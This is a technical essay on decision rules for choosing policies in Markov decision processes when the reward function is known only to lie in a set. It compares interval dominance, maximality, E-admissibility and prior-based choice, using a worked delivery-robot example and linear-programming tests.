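# Choosing policies when the reward is only known to lie in a set

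## What it means to know a reward only up to a set

A reward function assigns a number to each action an artificial agent can take in each situation. A common way to build an agent is to write down or learn a reward function, then have the agent collect as much reward as it can over time. Often nobody can state the function exactly. A user may have given only rough limits, answers to some questions, or a few demonstrations of the task, and a whole set of reward functions fits that evidence equally well. This ambiguity matters when the best behaviour differs from one function to another, as it usually does, and the evidence gives no probabilities for weighing the functions against each other.

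Decision theorists have several rules for choosing a policy, or plan of behaviour, when the reward is known only to lie in a set. Interval dominance rejects a policy if its best value over the set is below another policy's worst value. Maximality rejects a policy if one other policy has higher value under every reward in the set. E-admissibility permits a policy only if it is the best available under at least one reward in the set. Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest shortfall from the best available policy is smallest. It is usually contrasted with maximin, the worst-case value rule, which picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. Most of the theory behind these rules concerns uncertain probabilities, so it needs some adapting for uncertain rewards.

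### Policies, visits and value

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has states, actions, a distribution over starting states, and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state (the transition probabilities). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The process also has a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ below 1, so a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as the same reward now. A policy picks an action in each state, possibly at random. Its value under r is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it earns. From here on, the agent knows the transition probabilities and is uncertain only about r.

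Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, write this value in a form that separates what a policy does from what doing it is worth. For a given policy, let f(s, a) be the total discounted probability of being in state s and taking action a: for every time step t, multiply γ^t by the probability that the agent is then in s and takes a, and add up the results. These numbers are the policy's discounted visitation frequencies. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a robot spends the first step in a corridor and every later step in a kitchen. The corridor gets frequency 1, and the kitchen gets 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which comes to 9. The robot's value is therefore the corridor reward plus nine times the kitchen reward. In general,

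value of the policy under r = Σ r(s, a) f(s, a) = r·f.

The frequencies determine the policy, since dividing f(s, a) by its sum over all actions in s gives the probability of choosing a in s.

The important thing is that f depends on the policy and the dynamics and not at all on r. So for a fixed policy, value is linear in the reward:

(θr1 + (1−θ)r2)·f = θ(r1·f) + (1−θ)(r2·f).

A fixed policy's value is linear in the reward r. If r is 30% one function and 70% another, the policy's value is 30% of its value under the first plus 70% of its value under the second. The value of the *best* policy is the maximum of these linear functions, one for each policy, so it is convex in r, with a kink wherever the best policy changes.

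### Where reward sets come from

Regan and Boutilier give three reasons why people find rewards hard to specify. It is difficult to turn the strength of a preference into a precise number. A full specification requires such a number for every state and action. People also easily confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-term value, because a state can look good just because it leads to other good ones.

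The simplest information to ask a user for is a bound. The user first gives an upper and a lower limit for r(s, a), then answers questions such as "is r(s, a) at least b?". If b is the midpoint of the interval, each answer halves it. Separate bounds on every entry make the reward set a box, and more general linear constraints make it a polytope, a flat-sided region that Regan and Boutilier write as Cr ≤ d.

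Comparison questions produce linear constraints too. When someone says which of two trajectories (recorded runs of behaviour) is better, the answer places r on one side of a plane, because the reward that a trajectory collects is linear in r. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) considers the limiting case of a teacher who can compare every pair of trajectories in an environment. The learner then has a complete ordering, and the candidates are all the reward weights consistent with it. These still form a region, because doubling every weight changes no comparison and, with finitely many trajectories, neither does a slight change in the weights' relative sizes.

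A reward set can also help choose which trajectories to ask people to compare. The method in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) counts a pair of trajectories as informative only if some reward in the current set favours the first and another favours the second. This approach relies on correct answers, because one mistake can permanently remove the true reward from the set. When answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer the better trajectory only with some probability, the paper instead measures uncertainty by the spread of predictions across ten learned reward models.

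Inverse reinforcement learning aims to infer the reward behind an expert's demonstrated behaviour, but Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, stress that even exact knowledge of the expert's policy does not single out a reward. If the expert is assumed to be optimal, for example, no demonstration can rule out a constant reward function, because it makes every policy optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) drops the assumption of optimality, learns from several demonstrators, and adds constraints that rule out rewards unable to separate the better demonstrators from the worse. Many rewards may still remain, so the method selects one that maximizes the gap between the average demonstrator and a deliberately poor baseline policy.

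*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats all these kinds of evidence in the same way. Each piece of feedback corresponds to the set of rewards consistent with it, and the reward set is the intersection of these sets. In the paper's small driving simulation, the unknown reward had only three components, and the learner received one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. The true difference in value between two other policies was 0.39, but the feedback was consistent with anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so it did not establish which policy was better.

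According to the same paper, most reward-learning methods pick an arbitrary reward from the set and optimise it as if it were the true one. The resulting policy isn't guaranteed to do well under the true reward, and the methods don't estimate how badly it might do.

### Six policies for a delivery robot

A delivery robot with six candidate policies can illustrate the rules. The base reward r1 increases with speed, and r2 increases with gentle handling. The owner cares about both, so the true reward is θr1 + (1−θ)r2 for some fixed θ that the robot is not given.

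The only evidence about the reward might be two answers from the owner. Suppose the owner first prefers a run that earns 18 more than its rival under r1 and 7 less under r2. Then 18θ is at least 7(1−θ), so θ is at least 0.28. The owner then turns down a run that earns 3 more than its rival under r1 and 7 less under r2. This means 3θ is at most 7(1−θ), so θ is at most 0.70. The reward set contains every reward with θ from 0.28 to 0.70.

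| Policy | Value under r1 | Value under r2 | Value at θ = 0.28 | Value at θ = 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| P2 | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 |
| P3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| P4 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.25 |
| P5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| P6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.932 | 2.78 |

The figures come from *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018), where the six options are bets on a coin and θ is the probability of heads. Each policy's value is linear in θ, so the last two columns contain its lowest and highest values over the set.

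The best policy depends on θ. P2 is worth 4(1−θ), P3 is worth 2 + θ, and P1 is worth 4θ. P2 and P3 are equal at θ = 0.4, and P3 and P1 are equal at θ = 2/3, so P2 is best below 0.4, P3 between 0.4 and 2/3, and P1 above 2/3. The other three policies are not best anywhere in the range. P5 is only 0.05 short of the best value at θ = 0.4, and P6 would be best only if θ were above 0.75.

### Decision rules, and what they borrow from credal sets

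A decision rule takes a menu of policies and a reward set and returns the permitted set, which consists of the policies on the menu that the rule does not reject. De Cooman and Troffaes (2003), in *Dynamic Programming for Discrete-Time Systems with Uncertain Gain*, similarly define optimality abstractly as an operator that maps any set of options to one of its subsets. The permitted set may contain one policy or many. For the robot's six policies, with no randomising among them, interval dominance rejects only P4, maximality rejects P4 and P6, and E-admissibility rejects P4, P5 and P6. Minimax regret and the worst-case value rule both select only P5.

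The menu of available policies matters as much as the reward set. The robot's six policies are a shortlist from the infinitely many that a full decision process allows, including randomised ones, and a conclusion about one menu may not hold for another. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) addresses this problem because the available transplant policies change over time. Its method therefore aims to recover each stakeholder's weights closely enough to reuse them on a new menu, since a guarantee about the loss on the old menu generally would not carry over.

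Most of these rules first appeared in work on imprecise probability, which represents a state of belief by a credal set, a set of probability distributions used when the evidence does not justify a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) defines the expected value of a gamble under a distribution p as the sum over outcomes of probability times payoff. This is a dot product, so it is linear in p. The value of a policy is also a dot product, with the reward r in place of the probabilities and the visitation frequencies in place of the payoffs. The rules only compare these values as p or r varies over its set, so their definitions carry over unchanged, as does any proof that needs only linearity and a closed, bounded, convex set.

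When the reward set is a bounded polytope, the match is exact. Every reward in the set is a weighted average of the corners, with non-negative weights that sum to one, so the weights work mathematically like a probability distribution over the corners. Each policy then behaves like a bet whose payoff is the policy's value under whichever corner comes up. This is why Troffaes's coin example could be recast as the robot example without changing any numbers. The meaning of θ does change, from a probability in the coin example to how much speed counts in the robot's true reward, where no chance is involved.

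De Cooman and Troffaes let the gains depend on an unknown state of the world that has no effect on the dynamics, and they use a credal set to describe what the decision-maker believes about that state. Knowing only that the reward lies in a set corresponds to the extreme case, where the credal set contains every distribution over the candidate rewards. Each distribution has a mean reward, and these means fill any gaps between the candidates. A policy can therefore be best for one of the means without being best for any candidate. For example, if the robot knew that θ was either exactly 0.28 or exactly 0.70, P3 would be best for neither value, although it is best over more than half of the segment between them.

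Ideas about sets of probability distributions carry over only partly to rewards, because rewards can be negative and need not sum to one. The rewards that explain a demonstration form an unbounded set, and Lazzati and Metelli point out in their paper on centroids that the worst-case shortfall is then infinite for every policy. We therefore have to bound the set first, for instance by restricting every entry of r to the range from −1 to 1, but it is unclear what bias that restriction introduces. Two reward functions can also differ only in their units or zero point, which has no counterpart among probability distributions.

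### Why not put a prior on the set?

The obvious alternative to all of these rules is to give θ a prior probability distribution and maximise expected value. Because value is linear in θ, a policy's expected value is its value at the mean of θ, so the prior affects the choice only through its mean. Lazzati and Metelli prove more generally that minimising the average shortfall over the reward set, under any weighting, is the same as planning with one mean reward. This requires only ordinary planning, an advantage over rules that must search the whole set.

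The choice depends on that one number, though. The robot chooses P2 if the mean is below 0.4, P3 if it is between 0.4 and 2/3, and P1 if it is higher. If the designer settles on 0.39 and the true value is 0.70, the robot earns 1.20, whereas P1 would have earned 2.80. Troffaes calls selecting a single probability here "necessarily arbitrary". The philosopher Isaac Levi held that refusing to select one can reflect clear thinking about limited evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes him on cases in which "making a numerically determinate judgement would be unwarranted and arbitrary".

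A Bayesian can fairly object that this overstates the difficulty. A prior is meant to express uncertainty before decisive evidence arrives, and in the robot's case several natural neutral priors lead to the same policy, P3. A uniform distribution over θ has mean 0.49. Spreading belief evenly over the ratio of speed to gentleness, θ/(1−θ), gives θ a mean of about 0.55, and spreading it evenly over the inverse ratio gives about 0.43. Only a fairly lopsided prior would lead to a different policy.

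A neutral prior is harder to construct in a full decision process. A popular "uninformative" prior is uniform over all reward functions with entries between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that in some environments this prior makes one policy more likely than another to be optimal before any observations, so it contains information the designer never had. Their replacement bounds the values that a reward induces and leaves the individual entries of r freer, which makes all deterministic policies equally likely to be the expert's. However, this prior depends on the environment and on the assumed model of the expert, and it may stop being neutral when the agent moves to a new environment, which is the situation the method is designed for. They use the prior as a mathematical device to balance optimism and pessimism, and do not assume that the expert's reward was drawn from it.

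Lazzati and Metelli have taken both positions. In their paper on robustness, they guard against the worst reward in the set because they have no distribution over it. In their paper on centroids, they find worst-case methods liable to be too conservative and prefer to average over the set. Both papers use the same kind of evidence about the reward, but they differ on whether a weighting that nobody believes is an acceptable way to avoid excessive caution.

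The best-known argument for a prior proves less than it seems to. The argument is that the robot has to run one of the six policies, and an observer can then say that it behaved as if θ had some particular value, so it would be more honest to choose that value openly. But the table shows that a robot that runs P3 behaves only as if θ were somewhere between 0.4 and 2/3. If it runs P5, it does not behave as if θ had any value at all, because no θ makes P5 best. A Bayesian will count that against P5. A defender of the worst-case value rule will answer that P5 guarantees 2.35 whatever the owner wants, while no other policy on the menu guarantees more than 2.28.

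Philosophers also reply that having no preference between two options is different from judging them equally good, an argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces through work by Mark Kaplan and others. A small improvement to one option shows the difference. P1 is ahead of P2 by 1.60 at one end of the reward set and behind by 1.76 at the other. If P1 gains 0.01 under both base rewards, a robot that had judged the policies equal would now prefer P1, but an undecided robot would remain undecided, because each policy is still far better than the other under some reward in the set. DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025) adds that an agent forced to choose need not commit to a single estimate. The agent can use the evidence to narrow the options and other considerations to decide among those that remain. Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) rejects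 this line of defence and argues from series of bets that a perfectly rational agent always has exact probabilities.

A reward set also has arbitrary features, as DiGiovanni concedes about the boundaries of credal sets. If the upper limit on θ were 0.66 instead of 0.70, P1 would not be best for any θ in the set, and if it were 0.80, P6 would be best for some θ in the set. How much this weakens the case for sets depends on where the limits came from. The robot's limits follow from two answers the owner gave, and anyone who doubts them can ask the owner again. An engineer who restricts every reward to between −1 and 1 for convenience has no such answers to support that range, much like the designer who picked 0.39.

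## Interval dominance and maximality: rejecting a policy because another beats it

Interval dominance and maximality both compare policies in pairs and reject one only when the other is better under every reward in the set. They differ in whether the two values compared must come from the same reward.

### Definitions and verdicts

Let R be a closed and bounded set of rewards, and let f and g be the visitation frequencies of two available policies. Let low(f) and high(f) be the smallest and largest values of r·f over all r in R.

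- Interval dominance rejects f if some g on the menu has low(g) > high(f).
- Maximality rejects f if some g on the menu has r·g > r·f for every r in R. Equivalently, the smallest value of r·(g − f) over R is positive.

A policy that maximality permits is called maximal, and every maximal policy also survives interval dominance. To see why, suppose that interval dominance rejects f because of g. Then for every r in R,

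r·g ≥ low(g) > high(f) ≥ r·f,

so g beats f under every reward, and f is not maximal.

To apply interval dominance to the delivery robot, it is enough to compare each policy's best value, high(f), with the highest worst value on the menu. If any policy's worst value exceeds high(f), the highest one does too. The highest worst value is P5's 2.35. P4 is worth at most 2.30, so the rule rejects it and keeps the other five. Without P5, the highest worst value would be P3's 2.28, and the rule would keep P4 too.

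Maximality requires checking whether one policy's lead over another is positive for every θ from 0.28 to 0.70. The lead is linear in θ, so if it is positive at both endpoints, it is also positive everywhere between them.

| Comparison | Lead at θ = 0.28 | Lead at θ = 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P1 over P6 | 0.188 | 0.02 |
| P5 over P4 | 0.05 | 1.10 |
| P1 over P2 | −1.76 | 1.60 |
| P1 over P3 | −1.16 | 0.10 |
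| P1 over P5 | −1.23 | 0.45 |
| P2 over P3 | 0.60 | −1.50 |
| P2 over P5 | 0.53 | −1.15 |
| P3 over P5 | −0.07 | 0.35 |

P1 beats P6 and P5 beats P4 at every θ in the range. In the other six rows the lead changes sign, so neither policy beats the other. Maximality therefore permits P1, P2, P3 and P5. We need not check whether P4 or P6 beats one of these four, because "beats under every reward" is transitive. If P6 beat P3, for example, then P1 would beat P3 too.

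Under maximality, one policy cannot rule out another if the two tie under even a single reward. If the upper limit on θ were 0.75, P1 and P6 would both be worth 3.00 at that limit, and maximality would permit P6 even though it is worse than P1 everywhere else in the set. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, distinguishes dominance with and without ties using terms from multi-objective planning. One policy Pareto dominates another if it is at least as good under every reward and better under at least one, and strictly Pareto dominates it if it is better under all of them. For a finite list of rewards, maximality rejects only the strictly Pareto-dominated policies. A designer who also wants to reject policies like P6 can remove the Pareto-dominated policies first.

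Terminology in this literature can be misleading. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) calls a policy "nondominated" if it is optimal for some feasible reward. This criterion is E-admissibility, which P5 does not meet even though it is maximal.

Gaps in the reward set do not affect either rule. Both rules use only the minimum and maximum of linear functions over the set, and filling in the gaps leaves these unchanged. If the robot knew that θ was exactly 0.28 or exactly 0.70, both rules would still give the verdicts above. Gaps can, however, change which policies are E-admissible, as happened with P3 earlier.

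Under both rules, new evidence that narrows R can remove policies from the permitted set but never add any. Troffaes makes this point about credal sets, and it also holds for rewards, because a policy that beats another under every reward in R also beats it under every reward in a part of R. If a third answer from the owner raised the lower limit on θ to 0.36, P3 would be worth at least 2.36, and both rules would reject P5.

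### What separate ranges leave out

Interval dominance keeps P6 because P1's range, 1.12 to 2.80, overlaps P6's range, 0.932 to 2.78. But the comparison that the rule makes is between P1's value at θ = 0.28 and P6's value at θ = 0.70. The owner has only one θ. Whatever it is, both policies face it together, and P1 comes out ahead by at least 0.02. The general relation is

min r·(g − f) ≥ min r·g − max r·f,

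where the left side uses one reward for both policies and the right side may use two different ones. For P1 and P6, the left side is 0.02 and the right side is −1.66.

Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, draw the same situation for an event whose probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7. One of the two actions has the higher expected value at every probability in that range, yet interval dominance rejects neither.

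The two rules agree about a pair of policies when one has a constant value, because only the other policy's value can vary. That is why P5, which is worth 2.35 at every θ, eliminates P4 under both rules.

Interval dominance can lose a lot of information in a decision process, because policies often share much of their behaviour. Suppose two policies both start with one step in a corridor whose reward lies anywhere between −5 and 5. After that, one earns 10 and the other earns 8, under every reward in the set. Their values range from 5 to 15 and from 3 to 13, and because these ranges overlap, interval dominance permits both policies. Maximality takes the difference between the two values under each reward, so the corridor's reward cancels and the first policy always leads by exactly 2. Maximality therefore rejects the second policy, which interval dominance keeps only because the corridor's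 reward is uncertain, even though that reward has no effect on which policy is better.

The argument for interval dominance is that ranges are easy to get. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, use it for this reason to decide when a language model should commit to an answer. They train several adapters, small add-ons to a fixed model, and record the lowest and highest probability that any adapter gives to each answer. The system commits to an answer if its lowest probability exceeds the highest probability of every alternative. Otherwise, it returns every answer that no alternative beats in this way. In multiple-choice tests on three open-weight models, it committed on 73–91% of questions and was right on 89–98% of those. When the researchers corrupted the accompanying text, it committed on 65–71% of questions,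 down from 87–92%.

These are good results for a rule with no threshold to tune. Manchingal and colleagues note that maximality needs the full credal set and not just the bounds, but this is hardly an obstacle for multiple-choice questions. The corners of the set are the adapters, so we only need to check whether every adapter ranks one answer above another. Suppose one adapter gives two answers probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40, and another gives them 0.30 and 0.20. Both adapters favour the first answer, but interval dominance returns both answers because the first answer's lowest probability, 0.30, is below the second's highest, 0.40. Maximality would return a single answer at least as often as interval dominance, though those answers might be less accurate.

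### The cost of comparing policies

For n policies, Troffaes counts 2n range computations for interval dominance (a minimum and a maximum for each policy) and n² − n pairwise computations for maximality. In general, each computation is a linear program, the problem of maximising or minimising a linear function under linear constraints. With 256 policies, interval dominance takes 512 linear programs and maximality takes 65,280. Troffaes suggests interval dominance as a first filter because it takes less computation and, by the proof above, never removes a maximal policy.

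Interval dominance needs only 2n − 1 programs, because the policy with the highest worst value always survives and we don't need to compute its maximum. For maximality, *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2019) reduces the count by first sorting the policies by their value under any one member of the set. A policy can't beat another that is at least as good under that member, so each policy needs comparing only with those above it. This takes between n − 1 and n(n − 1)/2 programs, depending on how many policies are maximal.

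The robot's policies, sorted from highest to lowest value at θ = 0.49, are P3, P5, P2, P1, P6 and P4. P3 comes first, so it is maximal and needs no comparisons. If we compare each of the others with the policies above it, from the top down, and stop when one beats it, we need 12 comparisons instead of 30. Interval dominance needs 11 range computations for the same policies, so it is only slightly less work here.

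Nakharutai and colleagues also save time within each linear program. Maximality depends only on the sign of the smallest lead, so the solver can stop once it has determined the sign, well before it finds the exact value. They tested their method on 100 random menus per setting, with 16, 64 or 256 options and varying numbers of survivors. It was the fastest in every setting, and about ten times faster than an approach that solves one large program per option.

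The filter did less well. Running interval dominance first helped the approach with large programs, but it slowed both the sorted method and an older pairwise method, even on menus where it removed many options, because computing the ranges took more time than the filter saved. So Troffaes's suggestion is logically sound, but whether it saves time depends on how fast the second step is.

Those tests used a fairly basic version of interval dominance. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2021), in *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Γ-Maximin, Γ-Maximax and Interval Dominance*, later added the same early stopping to it. Their algorithm first finds the highest worst value, then computes each option's best value only until it is clear whether that best value is above or below the highest worst value. This outperformed the standard algorithm in most cases, but did worse when the constraints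 defining the credal set far outnumbered the options and outcomes, because finding a starting point for the solver then took too long. That exception could matter for reward learning, where a long questionnaire can produce many constraints on a few reward weights. The 2021 tests compare versions of interval dominance only with one another, so they don't show whether the faster version would be a worthwhile filter for maximality.

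Speed is also a weaker reason to use interval dominance when decisions come in stages. Kikuti and colleagues found that interval dominance can permit a plan at the start and later reject an action in that plan.

### Testing one policy against every other

A full decision process has too many policies to compare in pairs, since even ten states and three actions give 59,049 deterministic ones. But a single linear program can test one policy f against all the others.

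This works because visitation frequencies obey linear constraints. Non-negative numbers g(s, a) are the frequencies of some policy exactly when, for every state s′,

Σₐ g(s′, a) = α(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) g(s, a),

where α(s′) is the probability of starting in s′ and P(s′ | s, a) is the transition probability. The left side is the total discounted time that the policy spends in s′. The right side counts the ways of getting there, by starting in s′ or by arriving from another step.

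The maximality test is then to solve

maximise over g: the minimum over r in R of r·(g − f).

Choosing g = f gives zero, so the optimum is never negative. If it is positive, the optimal g beats f under every reward, so maximality rejects f. If it is zero, no policy beats f under every reward, so f is maximal.

When R is a finite list r₁, …, r_K, the test becomes a linear program with one extra variable t: maximise t subject to t ≤ rᵢ·(g − f) for each i. Grand-Clément gives this program for the worst-case value rule, with g in place of g − f. Testing f for maximality is therefore the same as planning for the worst case with values measured relative to f's.

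When R is a polytope Cr ≤ d, its corners could serve as the list, but there may be far too many of them. If each of the 30 rewards in the example with ten states has its own upper and lower limit, R has 2³⁰ corners, more than a billion. Linear programming duality avoids listing them. For a fixed g, the minimum of r·(g − f) subject to Cr ≤ d equals the maximum of −d·y over non-negative vectors y with Cᵀy = f − g. The inner problem is now a maximisation like the outer one, so the two merge:

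maximise −d·y over g ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0, subject to Cᵀy = f − g and the constraints on visitation frequencies.

The program for the ten-state example has only 90 variables: 30 frequencies and 60 entries of y, one for each limit.

Each entry of y is the weight on a piece of evidence, so the entries show which evidence a rejection depends on. P1's lead over P6 is 0.3 − 0.4θ, and the owner's second answer established that θ ≤ 0.70. Multiplying that inequality by 0.4 gives 0.4θ ≤ 0.28, so the lead is at least 0.02. The second answer has weight 0.4 and the first has weight zero. Rejecting P6 therefore depends only on the second answer, and an engineer who is uneasy about rejecting it knows which question to ask again.

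The optimal g is also a good replacement for f, because no policy beats g under every reward. Such a policy would have a larger guaranteed lead over f than g does, and the program would have found it. So the test either confirms that f is maximal or returns a maximal policy that beats f.

The program is this simple because one g has to beat f under every reward. Regret allows the competing policy to change with the reward, and Regan and Boutilier need a mixed integer program to find a policy's largest regret. Such a program includes yes-or-no variables and is generally much harder to solve. The test also relies on known transition probabilities. Grand-Clément proves that if the rewards and the transitions are both uncertain, even deciding whether one fixed policy's worst value falls below a given number is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known. Finally, the test assumes that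 the agent does not see its reward while it acts. If it did, and θ were either 0.28 or 0.70, a few steps might be enough to tell which.

### Walley's argument from prices

The statistician Peter Walley gave maximality its standard defence, which Troffaes sets out. Walley interprets a gamble's lowest expected value as the highest price an agent should be willing to pay for it, because at any lower price the purchase has a positive expected value under every distribution in the credal set. Swapping f for g is itself a gamble, worth g − f. If its lowest expected value is positive, the agent should be willing to pay something to make the swap, and that willingness is a clear sign of strictly preferring g to f.

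In the robot's case, the owner could pay 0.01 to replace P6 with P1 and still gain at least 0.01 whatever θ is. This is a strong objection to interval dominance, which permits the robot to keep P6. Interval dominance treats the swap as two separate deals, valuing P1 at its lowest, 1.12, as if buying it, and P6 at its highest, 2.78, as if selling it. The swap therefore appears to risk a loss of 1.66, although no reward in the set would produce that loss.

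The argument needs care when it moves from probabilities to rewards, because the rewards in a set need not share a common scale. A price is a fixed amount subtracted from the agent's value, so it makes sense only if one unit of value means the same thing under every reward in the set. Walley's setting meets this condition because all gambles pay out on a single utility scale.

Another limit of Walley's argument is that it explains why an agent should reject a policy when another beats it under every reward, but gives no positive reason to choose a policy that no single rival beats. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) accordingly describes maximality and interval dominance as screens, which remove dominated strategies without forcing a unique choice. P5 passes such a screen because no single policy on the menu beats it, even though running P2 with probability 20% and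 P3 with probability 80% is worth 2.40 at every θ. By Walley's own reasoning, an owner who could have that mixture should pay up to 0.05 to exchange P5 for it.

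## E-admissibility: permitting only what is best under some reward

A policy f is E-admissible if some reward r in the set R makes it the best on the menu, or ties it for best:

r·f ≥ r·g for every policy g on the menu.

The "E" in E-admissibility stands for "expectation". Troffaes credits the rule to the statistician I. J. Good, who described it in 1952, and to Isaac Levi, who formulated it for sets of probabilities in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974). In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999), Levi describes an agent by a set of permissible probability distributions and a set of permissible utility functions, and admits an option only if it is best under some permissible combination of the two. This version applies directly to the robot, which has one known distribution and many utility functions.

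When the rule permits several policies, they need not be equally good. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) interprets such a result to mean that the other options are rejected, but there is too little information to choose among the permitted ones.

### One reward for all rivals

A policy is maximal if it is at least as good as each rival under some reward in the set, which may differ from rival to rival. It is E-admissible if it is at least as good as all of them under a single reward. Every E-admissible policy is therefore maximal, and the two rules agree when there are only two policies to choose from.

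The delivery robot's P5, which is worth 2.35 at every θ, is maximal but not E-admissible. P2 is worth 4(1−θ), so P5 is at least as good as P2 when θ ≥ 0.4125. P3 is worth 2 + θ, so P5 is at least as good as P3 when θ ≤ 0.35. The reward set contains values of θ in both ranges, so neither P2 nor P3 beats P5 throughout the set. But the ranges don't overlap, so P5 is not best at any single θ.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give an even simpler case in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. Option f pays 1 if some event happens, g pays 1 if it does not, and h pays 0.4 either way. The probability of the event is between 0.25 and 0.75. Maximality permits all three options, E-admissibility permits only f and g, and the worst-case value rule selects only h. Levi describes this pattern as the worst-case rule requiring an option that maximality only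 permits.

We can measure the gap between the rules by varying the value of h. Maximality permits h if it is worth at least 0.25, because f and g can each be worth as little as that. E-admissibility permits h only if it is worth at least 0.5, because at every probability either f or g is worth at least 0.5.

### Mixtures and Walley's theorem

The reason to reject P5 is that the mixture already mentioned, which runs P2 with probability 1/5 and P3 with probability 4/5, beats it at every θ. That mixture is always worth 2.40. Any other mixture of P2 and P3 that runs P2 between about 12% and 23% of the time also beats P5 throughout the reward set.

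No mixture can do this to an E-admissible policy. Suppose f is best under some reward r*, and mix the policies g₁, …, gₙ with probabilities w₁, …, wₙ. The mixture's value under r* is

Σ wᵢ (r*·gᵢ) ≤ Σ wᵢ (r*·f) = r*·f,

so the mixture is not ahead of f under r*. This is Troffaes's proof with rewards in place of probabilities.

But mixing two E-admissible policies can produce a policy that is not E-admissible. Tossing a fair coin between P1 and P2 is worth 2.00 at every θ, while P3 is worth at least 2.28. *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information* (Utkin and Augustin, 2005) proves that a mixture is best under a given probability distribution only if every option in it is. All mixtures of P2 and P3 are E-admissible because both policies are best at θ = 0.4, and all mixtures of P1 and P3 are E-admissible because both are best at θ = 2/3. P1 and P2 are never best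 at the same θ, so no mixture of the two is E-admissible.

Walley proved that maximality and E-admissibility permit the same options when the menu is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, and the set of probabilities is closed and convex. Schervish and colleagues proved this again and added that, when the menu is finite, for any option that is never best, some mixture of the options that are sometimes best does better under every distribution in the set.

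The theorem also holds for a closed, bounded and convex reward set, and a short proof uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, note that the economist David Pearce took this route to a closely related result in 1984. For a policy f, a convex menu and a reward set R, the minimax theorem gives

max over g of min over r of r·(g − f) = min over r of max over g of r·(g − f).

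The left side is the largest lead over f that any policy on the menu can guarantee, and it is positive exactly when f is not maximal. The right side is the smallest amount by which f falls short of the best policy, and it is positive exactly when f is not E-admissible. Since the two sides are equal, f is maximal exactly when it is E-admissible. For P5, both sides equal 2.40 − 2.35 = 0.05, which is the lead the mixture guarantees and also P5's smallest shortfall, at θ = 0.4.

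In a Markov decision process, the visitation frequencies of all policies, including randomised ones, form a convex set because they are defined by linear constraints. The averaged frequencies 0.2f₂ + 0.8f₃ therefore belong to a single policy that randomises action by action, so the robot can get the same value without drawing a policy at the start. When every randomised policy is available and the reward set is closed, bounded and convex, maximality and E-admissibility permit the same policies. The rules can differ only if the agent must choose from a restricted class of policies, such as a shortlist or the deterministic policies, or if the reward set is not convex or lacks part of its boundary.

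### Searching for a reward that makes a policy best

For a finite menu and a reward set defined by Cr ≤ d, f is E-admissible if some r in the set satisfies r·(f − g) ≥ 0 for every g on the menu. These conditions are all linear in r, so one linear program can check whether f is E-admissible. Utkin and Augustin gave this test for probabilities. The test only has to compare f with the unmixed options, since a mixture is never worth more than the best option in it. A menu of 256 policies takes 256 programs, compared with 65,280 pairwise programs in the basic test for maximality, but each of the 256 is larger because it includes a constraint for every other policy.

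If the search fails, the constraints reveal which mixture beats the policy. P5 would need a θ with

2.35 ≥ 4 − 4θ (against P2) and 2.35 ≥ 2 + θ (against P3).

Adding one fifth of the first inequality to four fifths of the second cancels θ and leaves 2.35 ≥ 2.40, which is false. The multipliers 1/5 and 4/5 are also the mixture's probabilities.

For a full decision process, we can replace the list of rivals with one number V(s) for each state. The program chooses r and V together to

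minimise Σ α(s) V(s) − r·f, subject to Cr ≤ d and V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every s and a.

The constraints force V(s) to be at least the value of behaving optimally from s onwards. The minimum is therefore f's smallest shortfall over the reward set, and f is E-admissible exactly when this minimum is zero. With ten states and three actions, the program has 40 unknowns. It is the dual of the earlier program that tested a policy for maximality against all others, so the two have the same optimal value. The earlier program finds the policy with the largest guaranteed lead over f, and this one finds the reward under which f comes closest to being best.

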